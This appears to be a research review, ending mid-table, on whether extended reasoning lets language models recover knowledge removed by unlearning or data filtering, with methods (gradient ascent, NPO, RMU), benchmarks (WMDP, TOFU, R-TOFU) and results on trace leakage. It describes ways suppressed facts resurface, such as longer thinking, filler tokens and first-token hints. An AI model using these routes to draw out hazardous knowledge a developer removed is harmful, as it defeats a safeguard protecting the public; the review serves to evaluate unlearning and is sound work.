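# Whether extended reasoning recovers knowledge removed by unlearning or data filtering

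## How knowledge is kept out of a model, and how reasoning might bring it back

A large language model is a program trained on trillions of words of text to predict how a document continues. In training, it learns many facts, but also material its developer would rather keep out, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, a private person's details, or passages of a copyrighted novel. The two main ways to keep such material out are data filtering, which removes it from the text before training begins, and unlearning, which trains a finished model further so that it stops producing the material. Both aim to create a knowledge gap, meaning something that a developer deliberately prevented a model from knowing or made it stop stating.

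Many current models are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A model that can't supply a removed fact when it answers at once may be able to after writing several thousand words on the subject. It might remember the fact or work it out from other things it knows, and those would be very different failures.

Suppose that a steam ferry sank in 1931 at the fictional town of Oskerby, and that a developer wants to keep a model from giving the year. With filtering, the developer removes the date from the training data, so the model is never trained on it. With unlearning, the developer takes a model already trained on the date and adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that training sets) until it stops giving the date. If the adjustment left the fact somewhere in the weights, longer reasoning could conceivably recover it. The filtered model has no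 stored date to recover, provided that the filter caught every mention of it.

### Filtering

The simplest filters work on whole documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) checked each training document against a list of blocked terms and passed any document with two or more of them to a small classifier, which judged the content. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and left the rest of the document alone. In one variant, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them.

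The filtering is this fine-grained because models learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from short phrases quoted in its English training documents. A document filter for the Oskerby ferry would delete the local history page but might well miss a remark about 1931 in somebody's travel diary.

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some filtering for safety, though it is often fairly basic. In a recent example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data but left filtering for individual harms until future training runs. A developer that reports filtering its data may therefore not have removed a whole field of hazardous science.

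What if the filter does catch everything? *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats the question with information theory. Take the harmful documents and the safe documents as two independent samples, and train on the safe ones only. Write $\mathcal{D}_H$ for the harmful sample and $\Theta$ for the trained weights. The mutual information between them, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, is then zero:

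$$I(\mathcal{D}_H;\Theta)=0$$

Excluding documents from training gives the strongest possible guarantee that a model did not learn from them, but it does not guarantee that the model knows nothing about their topic. For example, a model that never saw a sentence about a ferry may have read a lot about the bridge that replaced it. The paper notes that safe data can still support the harmful task.

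### Unlearning

A developer who wants material out of a finished model could retrain from scratch without it, which is usually far too expensive. Unlearning is the cheap substitute. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define its goal by reference to the expensive version: the altered model should behave like one whose training never included the unwanted examples. Those examples are the forget set, $\mathcal{D}_f$. The examples on which performance must hold up are the retain set, $\mathcal{D}_r$. Most methods then fit one template, which Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write as

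$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta;\mathcal{D}_f)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta;\mathcal{D}_r)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ is a forget loss that falls as the model loses the material, $\ell_r$ is a retain loss that rises as the model gets worse at everything else, and the positive number $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. Without the retain loss, training could produce a model that forgets the ferry by answering "I don't know" to every question.

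The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, and the oldest idea is gradient ascent. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after text $x$. Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

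With "When did the Oskerby ferry sink?" as $x$ and "1931" as $y$, each step makes the year less likely to follow the question. This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues show on a simple classifier that the update from an example stays about the same size even after the model has stopped predicting its label. Training therefore keeps damaging the model long after it has stopped giving the answer, and its output eventually becomes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

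Their repair is negative preference optimization, or NPO. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keeps only the rejected half. The forget set supplies the rejected answers. With $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the model as it was before unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

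The 1 added inside the logarithm makes the loss approach zero, rather than minus infinity, as the probability of "1931" goes to zero. The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio of new to old probability. At the start, $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier falls to about 0.02 once "1931" has dropped to a hundredth of its old probability, so the example has little further effect on training. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches 1 for any $r$, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

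Both losses measure only whether the model still outputs "1931" after the question, with no term for how the weights store the year.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works further in. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it as a way to spoil the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads. They draw one random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 and keep it fixed. Then they train the model so that, at a chosen layer, its activations on forget text move toward a scaled-up copy of that vector, while its activations on retain text stay where they were:

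$$\ell_f=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert_2^2\big],\qquad \ell_r=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x)-M_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

$M_\theta(x)$ is the activation of the model in training, $M_{\theta_0}(x)$ is that of the frozen original, and $c$ sets the size of the target. In practice, the losses average over the tokens of each text. The idea is that oversized, meaningless activations in an early layer leave the later layers with nothing they can use. The retain text can be ordinary (Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles).

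RMU updates only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it therefore "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The same worry applies to unlearning in general. If the training has only made a fact hard to retrieve, the model might still retrieve it another way.

### Two benchmarks

Researchers need a way to measure a gap, and two test sets come up again and again.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is the benchmark that Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To test for hazardous knowledge indirectly without revealing it, experts wrote questions about material that is closely related to the dangerous parts or leads up to them, and removed anything sensitive. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they caution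 that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to put the pieces together. They scored a model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D immediately after the question, so it could not reason before answering.

Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, but a model can score higher without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They also gave three models the options without the question, and all three picked the right answer on 405 items, nearly a third of the set. Three independent random guessers would all be right on fewer than 2% of items. O'Brien and colleagues removed those items from their own tests, but much other work uses the full set, where a score somewhat above 25% does not necessarily mean that any hazardous knowledge survived.

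*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), gets around the problem of not knowing what a model was trained on by using invented people. GPT-4 made up 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each, so no earlier training data could have included them. The experimenter trains a model on all 200, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. A second model, trained only on the authors to be kept, shows how a model behaves when it has never learned about the others. Such a control is easy to make for invented authors but very expensive for virology, because someone has to train a whole model from scratch on filtered data.

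The main TOFU test compares the average probability a model assigns to several wrong answers with the probability it assigns to a reworded right one, and checks whether the unlearned model's ratios look like the control's. A model that no longer gives the right answer will fail if it still assigns that answer a high probability relative to the wrong ones.

A model learns TOFU's authors in one short burst of extra training but learns most real knowledge from many documents over a long first training, so success at removing the authors may be weak evidence that a method can remove real knowledge. GPT-4 was also instructed to give each author a name that fit their birthplace, sex and year of birth, so a model that has forgotten everything about an author can still make a decent guess at the country from the name. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) later added written reasoning to the same questions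 so that researchers could run the test on reasoning models.

### What a reasoning model writes

A reasoning model first works through the problem in a reasoning trace, which sits between an opening and a closing marker, and then gives its final answer. The trace tends to ramble, often with "wait" and "but" as the model drops one possibility for another.

A reasoning trace might help with a knowledge gap because the model predicts each new token from the question and everything it has written so far. Gradient ascent and NPO lower $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability of "1931" immediately after the question. If the model first writes a trace $r$, the relevant probability is $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,r)$. The forget set may contain nothing like $r$, which could be a few hundred words about the harbour and the inquiry into the sinking, so the model may not have been trained to suppress the answer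 in that context.

Trace leakage means that removed content appears in the reasoning trace, whether or not the final answer contains it. For example, a model could write "the ferry went down in 1931" in its trace and then answer that it does not know.

Experimenters can control how much a model thinks. To turn thinking off, they usually insert an empty thinking block, so that the model goes straight to the answer. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that this is the official method for the Qwen3 models, which their developers trained to answer directly after the empty block. In some other models, the official off setting uses a different prompt. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared the two methods in several such models, including Gemma 4, and accuracy on images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty block. A "no thinking" score therefore depends a little on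 how the experimenter turned thinking off.

The length of the thinking can also be adjusted. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a token budget that users can set for it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used a cruder method that works on most open models. They end the thinking early by inserting its closing marker, or extend it by replacing each closing marker the model produces with "Wait", after which the model continues. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) repeats the "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens.

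The other way to spend more computation is to ask the same question many times and collect the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues call this parallel scaling, as against the sequential kind in which one trace gets longer. Both enlarge the inference budget, the total computation spent on answering. The usual measure for repeated sampling is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

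$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k can be misleading on a four-option test, because a model that knows none of the answers and guesses at random has a pass@1 of 25%, a pass@5 of 76% and a pass@10 of 94%.

### Recall, derivation and guessing

Suppose a model with a gap in its knowledge reasons for a while and correctly answers that the ferry sank in 1931. This could have happened in at least three ways.

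The first is recall, in which the weights still hold the date and the model reaches it through its reasoning trace. Such a fact is called an encoded fact. A researcher can show that a fact is encoded if the model completes a passage like the training text, such as "The Oskerby ferry, which went down in the storm of", with the year. Unlearning may have broken the link from the direct question to the date and left other links intact. Recall in an unlearned model means the unlearning was incomplete. A filtered model can recall only what the filter missed.

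A model can derive a date it has not stored. For example, it might still know that the ferry sank in the year the Oskerby bridge opened and that the bridge opened in 1931. Neither fact alone gives the date of the sinking, so a filter or forget set aimed at that date might leave both in place, and the model can combine them in its reasoning trace. Both unlearned and filtered models can do this, and forgetting the target sentence more thoroughly would not prevent it. The developer would also have to remove the information about the bridge, and then perhaps the newspaper report on the bridge, with no obvious place to stop.

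Guessing can look like knowledge when a question is multiple choice. Suppose a model that has never heard of Oskerby is asked when the town's steam ferry sank, and the options are 1652, 1704, 1931 and 1958. It knows there were no steam ferries in 1652 or 1704, so it has a one in two chance of guessing correctly. If it also learns that Oskerby had no ferry after 1940, only 1931 is left, and it has derived the answer in a weak sense, by elimination. Without the options, it could say only that the ferry sank some time between the first steamboats and 1940.

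These routes are hard to tell apart by reading a trace. Wang and colleagues sort the traces of unlearned models by whether they add relevant facts or inferences, rule out wrong options, or point to the right answer, and they count all of these as leaks. That standard makes sense for a developer who wants no help of any sort to reach a user, but it doesn't show where the help came from. A model never trained on the ferry's date could also rule out 1652. Comparing the unlearned model with the never-exposed control helps separate the sources. If thinking raises the control's score as much as the unlearned model's, derivation and guessing are enough to explain the gain. Only a larger gain in the unlearned model suggests that some of the knowledge is still in its weights.

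## Why thinking helps a model recall facts it already stores

Comparing an unlearned model with a never-exposed control is informative only if thinking helps more with stored facts than with missing ones. It isn't obvious why it would, since a question like when the Oskerby ferry sank has no steps to work through. A model should be able to give the date immediately if it stores it, and thinking at length shouldn't help if it doesn't.

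Two studies from early 2026 examined how thinking affects recall in ordinary models, from which nobody had tried to remove the tested facts. They found that the models stored many facts they couldn't produce when asked, and that thinking recovered a good share of these.

### Testing storage and recall separately

A model that can't say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) may never have stored the fact, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it from that question. Both count as the same error in an accuracy score. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished the two cases by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

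Each fact links two things that the article names in a certain order, such as a ferry and the year it sank. Two of the ten questions about each fact test whether the model encodes it. In one, the model continues the article from just before the answer. In the other, it reads the same passage with a direct question in place of the last sentence, because a model trained to chat may continue a passage sensibly without stating the fact.

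Four more questions test recall without providing the passage. Two ask for the later of two details in the article ("In what year did the Oskerby ferry sink?"), and two ask for the earlier one ("Which ferry sank off Oskerby in 1931?"). The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

The model answers every question eight times, and a second model marks the answers. If $c_q$ of the answers to question $q$ are right and $i_q$ are wrong, the question's grade is

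$$g(q)=\frac{c_q}{c_q+i_q}$$

Write $\mathcal{E}_f$ for the two encoding questions about a fact $f$, and $\mathcal{Q}_f$ for the four recall questions. Then

$$\text{the model encodes } f \iff \exists\, q\in\mathcal{E}_f:\ g(q)>0.5$$

$$\text{the model knows } f \iff \forall\, q\in\mathcal{Q}_f:\ g(q)>0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if it usually gets at least one of the encoding questions right, but it knows the fact only if it usually gets all four recall questions right. The model always answers the encoding questions with thinking off, because thinking might let it work out the missing word. It answers the recall questions both with thinking on and with it off.

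Each fact falls into one of five profiles based on the results. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for GPT-5, one of the strongest models in the study, and for the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 61.6% | 43.5% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 21.5% | 20.3% |
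| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 12.2% | 19.0% |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 4.0% | 14.0% |

The test for recall is much stricter than the test for encoding, which widens the gap between them. A model that always answers three of the four recall questions correctly but fails the fourth counts as not knowing the fact. That standard suits someone who wants reliable answers, but a developer worried about leaks would care about a single success. The encoding questions could also overstate what a model has encoded if a passage gives enough hints for a guess. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that were hard to guess, and their main findings held at other pass marks, including 99%.

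### How much thinking recovers

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with it.

Larger models mainly store more facts. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion weights to 23% at 27 billion. The share that it stored but couldn't recall even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%.

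Recall fails most often on rare facts and reversed questions. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. But without thinking, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking helped more with rare facts, raising recall by about 20 points, compared with 11 for popular ones.

Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce. A model may therefore fail an open question and still use stored knowledge to pass a four-option test like WMDP.

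The most relevant finding for knowledge gaps is that thinking helps much more when the model has encoded the fact. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For facts that the model hadn't encoded, Calderon and colleagues report 5–20% in their text and 5–15% in a figure caption. The table above fits the wider range better, since GPT-5-mini recovered 3.2 out of 17.2, or 19%.

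Thinking would recover 40 to 65 of every 100 facts that a model encodes but can't recall without it, compared with 5 to 20 of every 100 facts that the model never encoded. At GPT-5's rates, it would recover about 64 and 17.

The rate at which thinking produces unencoded facts is uncertain for the strongest models because they have so few such facts. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40, and thinking produced about six of them. GPT-5-mini is a better test because it had about 360, and thinking produced nearly 70. Some of these answers may be guesses or derivations. Others may be facts that the model did store but that the two encoding questions failed to bring out.

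With thinking, most of the models trained to think were more often right at least once in eight tries, and also more often right seven times in eight. If thinking only made the answers more varied, the first measure would rise but the second wouldn't. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent. The benefit may therefore depend on training a model to think, as well as on the extra text, though Calderon and colleagues note that the model families differ in other ways too.

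Derivation is harder to rule out. A model that stores a fact probably also stores related facts from which it could work out the answer, so derivation would also work better for encoded facts. Calderon and colleagues prefer recall as the simpler explanation because each question requires a single link, not a chain of steps. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, and derivation could account for some of the 40–65%.

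Giving a model the first token of the correct answer is a much smaller intervention than thinking, but it also recovers many answers the model would otherwise get wrong. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models this token and let them finish the answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions with answers of two or more tokens.

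The correct first token may help a model guess, as knowing that an Olympic host city begins with P suggests Paris. To test this, Sok and colleagues also gave four of the models wrong first tokens that suited the type of question and were about as probable as the right ones. The models followed the wrong tokens too, but in 60–67% of cases they continued the correct token more confidently than the wrong one. That figure would have been about 50% if the token had helped only as a hint. In two Llama models, the correct first token fixed about 60% of the errors that sampled reasoning could also fix, but only 27–34% of the rest. In many of these failures, the models seem unable to start the answer but able to finish it once they have begun.

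### Extra computation and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models that can switch thinking on and off, so both settings use the same weights. They used two sets of 1,000 questions and collected 100 answers to each question in each setting. One set, SimpleQA-Verified, contains hard factual questions on many topics. The other, EntityQuestions, contains questions made from templates such as "Who is the author of X?"

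Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more at high $k$ than at $k=1$. It nearly doubled the score of the open model Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified at some values of $k$. So thinking helped models produce correct answers that they hardly ever gave without it, in addition to making likely answers more likely.

About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step, and thinking seemed to help on these as much as on the more complex ones, so the models weren't just breaking complicated questions into parts. There were too few complex questions to compare the two groups precisely.

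Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the length of a reasoning trace helps regardless of its content. They replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated until the filler was as long as the original, then had the model answer. Its accuracy on a single answer was 0.262 on SimpleQA-Verified, up from 0.206 with thinking off, and 0.554 on EntityQuestions, up from 0.457.

Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do to find a fact when it answers immediately. Filler adds no information, but the model performs computation at every filler token and can use the results when it answers.

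A single "Let me think." helped less than the long filler, so the gain doesn't come only from being in thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined steadily up to 16,384, the longest length tested.

When asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model incorrectly answered 2019 with thinking off. With thinking on, it correctly answered 2018, though in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the single "Let me think."

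Filler never fully matched real thinking, though it came fairly close for a single answer. Real thinking averaged 27.9% on 975 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions, compared with 26.2% for filler on all 1,000. The difference must come from what the model writes.

The traces for these questions contain few deductions. Mostly the model lists candidate answers, recalls related facts or describes a search. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts explained the improvement in recall. They named the effect factual priming, after the idea in psychology that bringing one concept to mind makes related concepts easier to recall.

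To test whether the facts a model recalls while thinking help it answer, researchers extracted the facts from each thinking trace and deleted any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. With thinking off, the model did considerably better when the remaining facts were added to the question than when filler of the same length was added. It did better still with thinking on and the list of facts in place of the trace, and on EntityQuestions this matched full thinking with far fewer tokens. The list could still mention the answer in passing, as one name among several. Deleting those mentions too reduced the benefit, but the list still helped clearly more than the filler.

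For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also named Birendra with thinking off when the researchers supplied that list but left out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

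The result resembles that of the encoding test by Calderon and colleagues, in which a model recalls a fact when given the opening of an article but not when asked a bare question. The related facts a model recalls in its reasoning trace may serve as a rough substitute for that opening.

A model can also invent facts while it reasons. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in each reasoning trace with a second model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was correct after 41.4% of the traces whose facts were all true and 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so part of this gap reflects difficulty. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. They didn't plant false facts in any trace, so they can't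 prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

### Training a model to recall better

Training also affects how well a model uses thinking to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that making three open reasoning models answer with an empty reasoning trace lowered their recall by 6.9 points on average. Telling models to think step by step raised recall by 0.8 points on average but mostly didn't help on mathematics problems. Ma and Hewitt concluded that the models had learned to reason well about mathematics but not to make the best use of thinking when recalling facts.

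They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA trivia questions using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The model wrote a reasoning trace before each answer, but the reward depended only on the answer. Recall on TriviaQA's test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. It also rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches that the model wasn't trained on in this experiment. On the much harder SimpleQA, where the model started at 3.5%, the gain was only 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

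The traces grew slightly longer on TriviaQA, from 94 tokens to 107 on average, but they didn't look better reasoned. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model mentioned Rabindranath Tagore, then answered "Abdul Hamid". The trained model wrote "Rudyard Kipling" at once. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right reasoning for recall is whatever retrieves the memory, even if it makes no sense to a reader. If so, a trace that looks useless may still have helped the model recall a removed fact.

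Training can improve a model's recall even when it answers without thinking. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, applied reinforcement learning to models that answered directly and found an average relative gain of about 27%. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so the models couldn't have learned the answers from the training.

Before the training, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question. On Natural Questions, the trained models correctly answered 6–13% of the questions where all 128 samples had been wrong. A few of these correct answers may be guesses, but a fact can evidently be in the weights and not appear in 128 samples. This makes it difficult to show by sampling that unlearning has removed anything.

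### Where thinking doesn't help

Thinking improves recall in some models but not others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 models with and without thinking and found higher factual accuracy with thinking in 18 of them. The average gain was 2.3 points, and individual results ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. Some of the losses probably came from models that refused more questions when thinking. The benefit was greatest at medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest questions, as one would expect if thinking can retrieve stored facts but can't create new ones. *ListQA* (2026), which tests recall of lists of facts, similarly found larger gains on simple lists than on complex ones.

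Even if turning thinking on helps a model recall facts, thinking for longer may not help further. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the amount of thinking in 14 reasoning models and found that more thinking did not consistently improve factual accuracy for most of them (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*). OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed.

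In some models, longer thinking mainly produced more wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. An unlearned model might also become more willing to guess as it thinks, and on a multiple-choice test some of those guesses would be right.

Zhao and colleagues also show mathematically why thinking can't supply a fact that the model has no information about. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model and $\hat R$ its final answer. However long the model thinks, and however many answers it samples, it has only the question and its own weights to work from. It follows that

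$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\;\le\;I(A;\hat p\mid c)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, as before. The final answer can't contain more information about the truth than the model did.

To apply this to missing facts, they consider arbitrary facts, whose answers are equally likely to be any of $m$ candidates and are unrelated to anything else in the training data. If the training data never mentioned such a fact, the right-hand side is zero and the model can only guess, with a $1/m$ chance of being correct. For example, if the Oskerby ferry could equally well have sunk in any of 50 years, no amount of thinking would raise the model's chance of naming the right year above 2%.

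Few real facts are that isolated. The inequality doesn't prevent a model from deriving the date of the sinking from facts it stores about the Oskerby bridge, and thinking may make this possible.

### What to expect from unlearned and filtered models

These results suggest that if unlearning leaves a fact in the weights and only makes it hard to retrieve, the fact should behave like one that an ordinary model encodes but can't recall. Thinking should often recover it, either in the final answer or as trace leakage. If filtering kept the fact out of the model altogether, thinking should recover it only occasionally, through derivation or a guess.

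Even if thinking helps a model recall stored facts, most of the facts that return after unlearning might not have still been in the weights. Suppose unlearning targets 1,000 facts, fully removes 900 and leaves 100 in the weights. At the rates Calderon and colleagues found, the model would recall 40 to 65 of the stored facts by thinking, and 45 to 180 of the removed ones. Without a never-exposed control, the number of recovered facts wouldn't show how many had survived.

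The prediction is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments involved unlearning or deliberate filtering. Gradient ascent and NPO train a model to stop giving a fact, which may damage the stored fact as well as the model's ability to retrieve it. An ordinary model that fails to recall a rare fact has had no such training. RMU disrupts the model's activations on the whole subject, so it could also impair recall of the related facts that would otherwise prime the answer. A model that can recall nothing true about the harbour or the inquiry may invent facts in its reasoning trace, and in ordinary models, traces with invented facts led to fewer correct answers.

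Unlearned facts could also be easier to recover than ordinary forgotten ones. Ordinary recall failures are most common among rare facts, but developers may want to remove famous ones, such as the plot of a bestselling novel. Famous facts have more connections through which a model could reach them.

The 5–20% rate is probably too high for filtered models. The facts that ordinary models failed to encode were scattered across Wikipedia, and the models had probably read plenty of related material. A filter that removes a whole subject also removes most of that material, so the model has much less to derive an answer from.

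## What unlearned reasoning models still write in their reasoning

In 2025, two groups applied standard unlearning methods to open reasoning models and checked both the reasoning traces and the answers for the removed facts. Yoon and colleagues used R-TOFU's questions about fictional authors, and Wang and colleagues used WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge. Both groups found removed content in many traces after it had stopped appearing in the answers.

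### Writing traces for invented authors

TOFU's original questions came without reasoning traces, and asking a model about the invented authors wouldn't produce realistic ones, because models have no information about them. Yoon and colleagues therefore started with traces about real authors. They listed 200 famous authors and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each of the 4,000 questions to be about one of them. They put these questions to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and kept its traces. GPT-4o then wrote a trace for each original question that led to the invented answer, following the style of the trace about the real author.

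In one example, the question is which award Xin Lee Williams won for the book *The City That Crumbled*. The trace first gives the Northern Star Award, then has a "Wait" and a check of the name, and ends with the same award. Traces often contain more information than the question requires. One question is only about the name of an author born in Taipei on a certain date, but its trace also includes two of his books and a prize.

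Yoon and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on all of this material. DeepSeek had made that model by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate R1's reasoning. After Yoon's team trained it, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones rose from 0.40 to 0.74 on questions about the authors later chosen for removal. The team then tried to remove what the model had learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

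### Scoring a trace step by step

Checking a reasoning trace for removed content is harder than checking a short answer. A model may repeat the same reasoning in a different order, and comparing the whole texts can miss the resemblance. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, the reasoning survived unlearning but its steps were rearranged. Its word overlap with the original trace was 0.38 when they compared whole texts and 0.52 when they compared individual steps. Comparing whole texts can also overstate the resemblance. In another example, the unlearned model repeated the original opening sentence but lost the important content, and the shared opening made the whole texts look similar.

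Step-by-step scoring takes each step of the original trace, finds the most similar step in the new one, and averages the results. If the original steps are $s_1^*,\dots,s_M^*$ and the new ones are $s_1,\dots,s_N$, then

$$\text{sim}_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{1\le i\le N}\text{sim}(s_i,s_j^*)$$

Yoon and colleagues calculate this once for word overlap, $R$, and once for similarity of meaning, $C$. They also have GPT-4o read the trace and grade how far it retains or hints at the correct answer, from 0 for no sign of it to 1 for full retention. With $J$ for that grade, the trace forgetting score is the harmonic mean of the three measures after subtracting each from 1:

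$$F_{\text{trace}}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{1-R}+\dfrac{1}{1-C}+\dfrac{1}{1-J}}$$

The answer forgetting score has the same form, but it compares whole answers and replaces $J$ with the share of answers that a small classifier classifies as implying the correct one. On both scores, higher means more forgotten.

A harmonic mean of three components can't exceed three times the lowest, so a model can't get a high forgetting score by changing its wording if GPT-4o still finds the fact in the model's trace.

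### Refusing to answer after reasoning to the answer

The widest gap came from a method called Answer IDK, short for "I don't know". It leaves the traces in the forget set as they were and replaces only the final answers with a statement of ignorance. With 1% of the authors to forget, the model scored 0.918 on answers and 0.082 on traces. (The two scores happen to add up to 1, but they are separate measurements.)

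A model that has forgotten nothing still scores above zero, because its wording varies a little each time. *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8B model trained on the same benchmark scored 0.16 on answers and 0.02 on traces before any unlearning. A trace score of 0.082 therefore indicates very little forgetting.

This is unsurprising given how Answer IDK trains the model. The original trace is part of the input, but the loss covers only the answer that follows. In the Oskerby example, the model would learn to write "I don't know" after a trace that ends with "so the ferry sank in 1931". Nothing in the training makes that trace less likely. The experiment shows that the suppression also doesn't spread from the answer back to the reasoning before it.

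The table gives the main results for Answer IDK and five other methods. "Hesitant reasoning" means a new trace, written by GPT-4o, that discusses the question without reaching an answer and ends in a refusal.

| Training on the forget set | Answers, 1% | Traces, 1% | Answers, 10% | Traces, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on answers only | 0.370 | 0.184 | 0.584 | 0.131 |
| Gradient ascent on traces only | 0.569 | 0.461 | 0.329 | 0.311 |
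| Gradient ascent on both | 0.380 | 0.430 | 0.336 | 0.341 |
| "I don't know" as answer only (Answer IDK) | 0.918 | 0.082 | 0.255 | 0.005 |
| "I don't know" as trace and answer | 0.343 | 0.407 | 0.246 | 0.200 |
| Hesitant reasoning, then a refusal | 0.675 | 0.535 | 0.388 | 0.180 |

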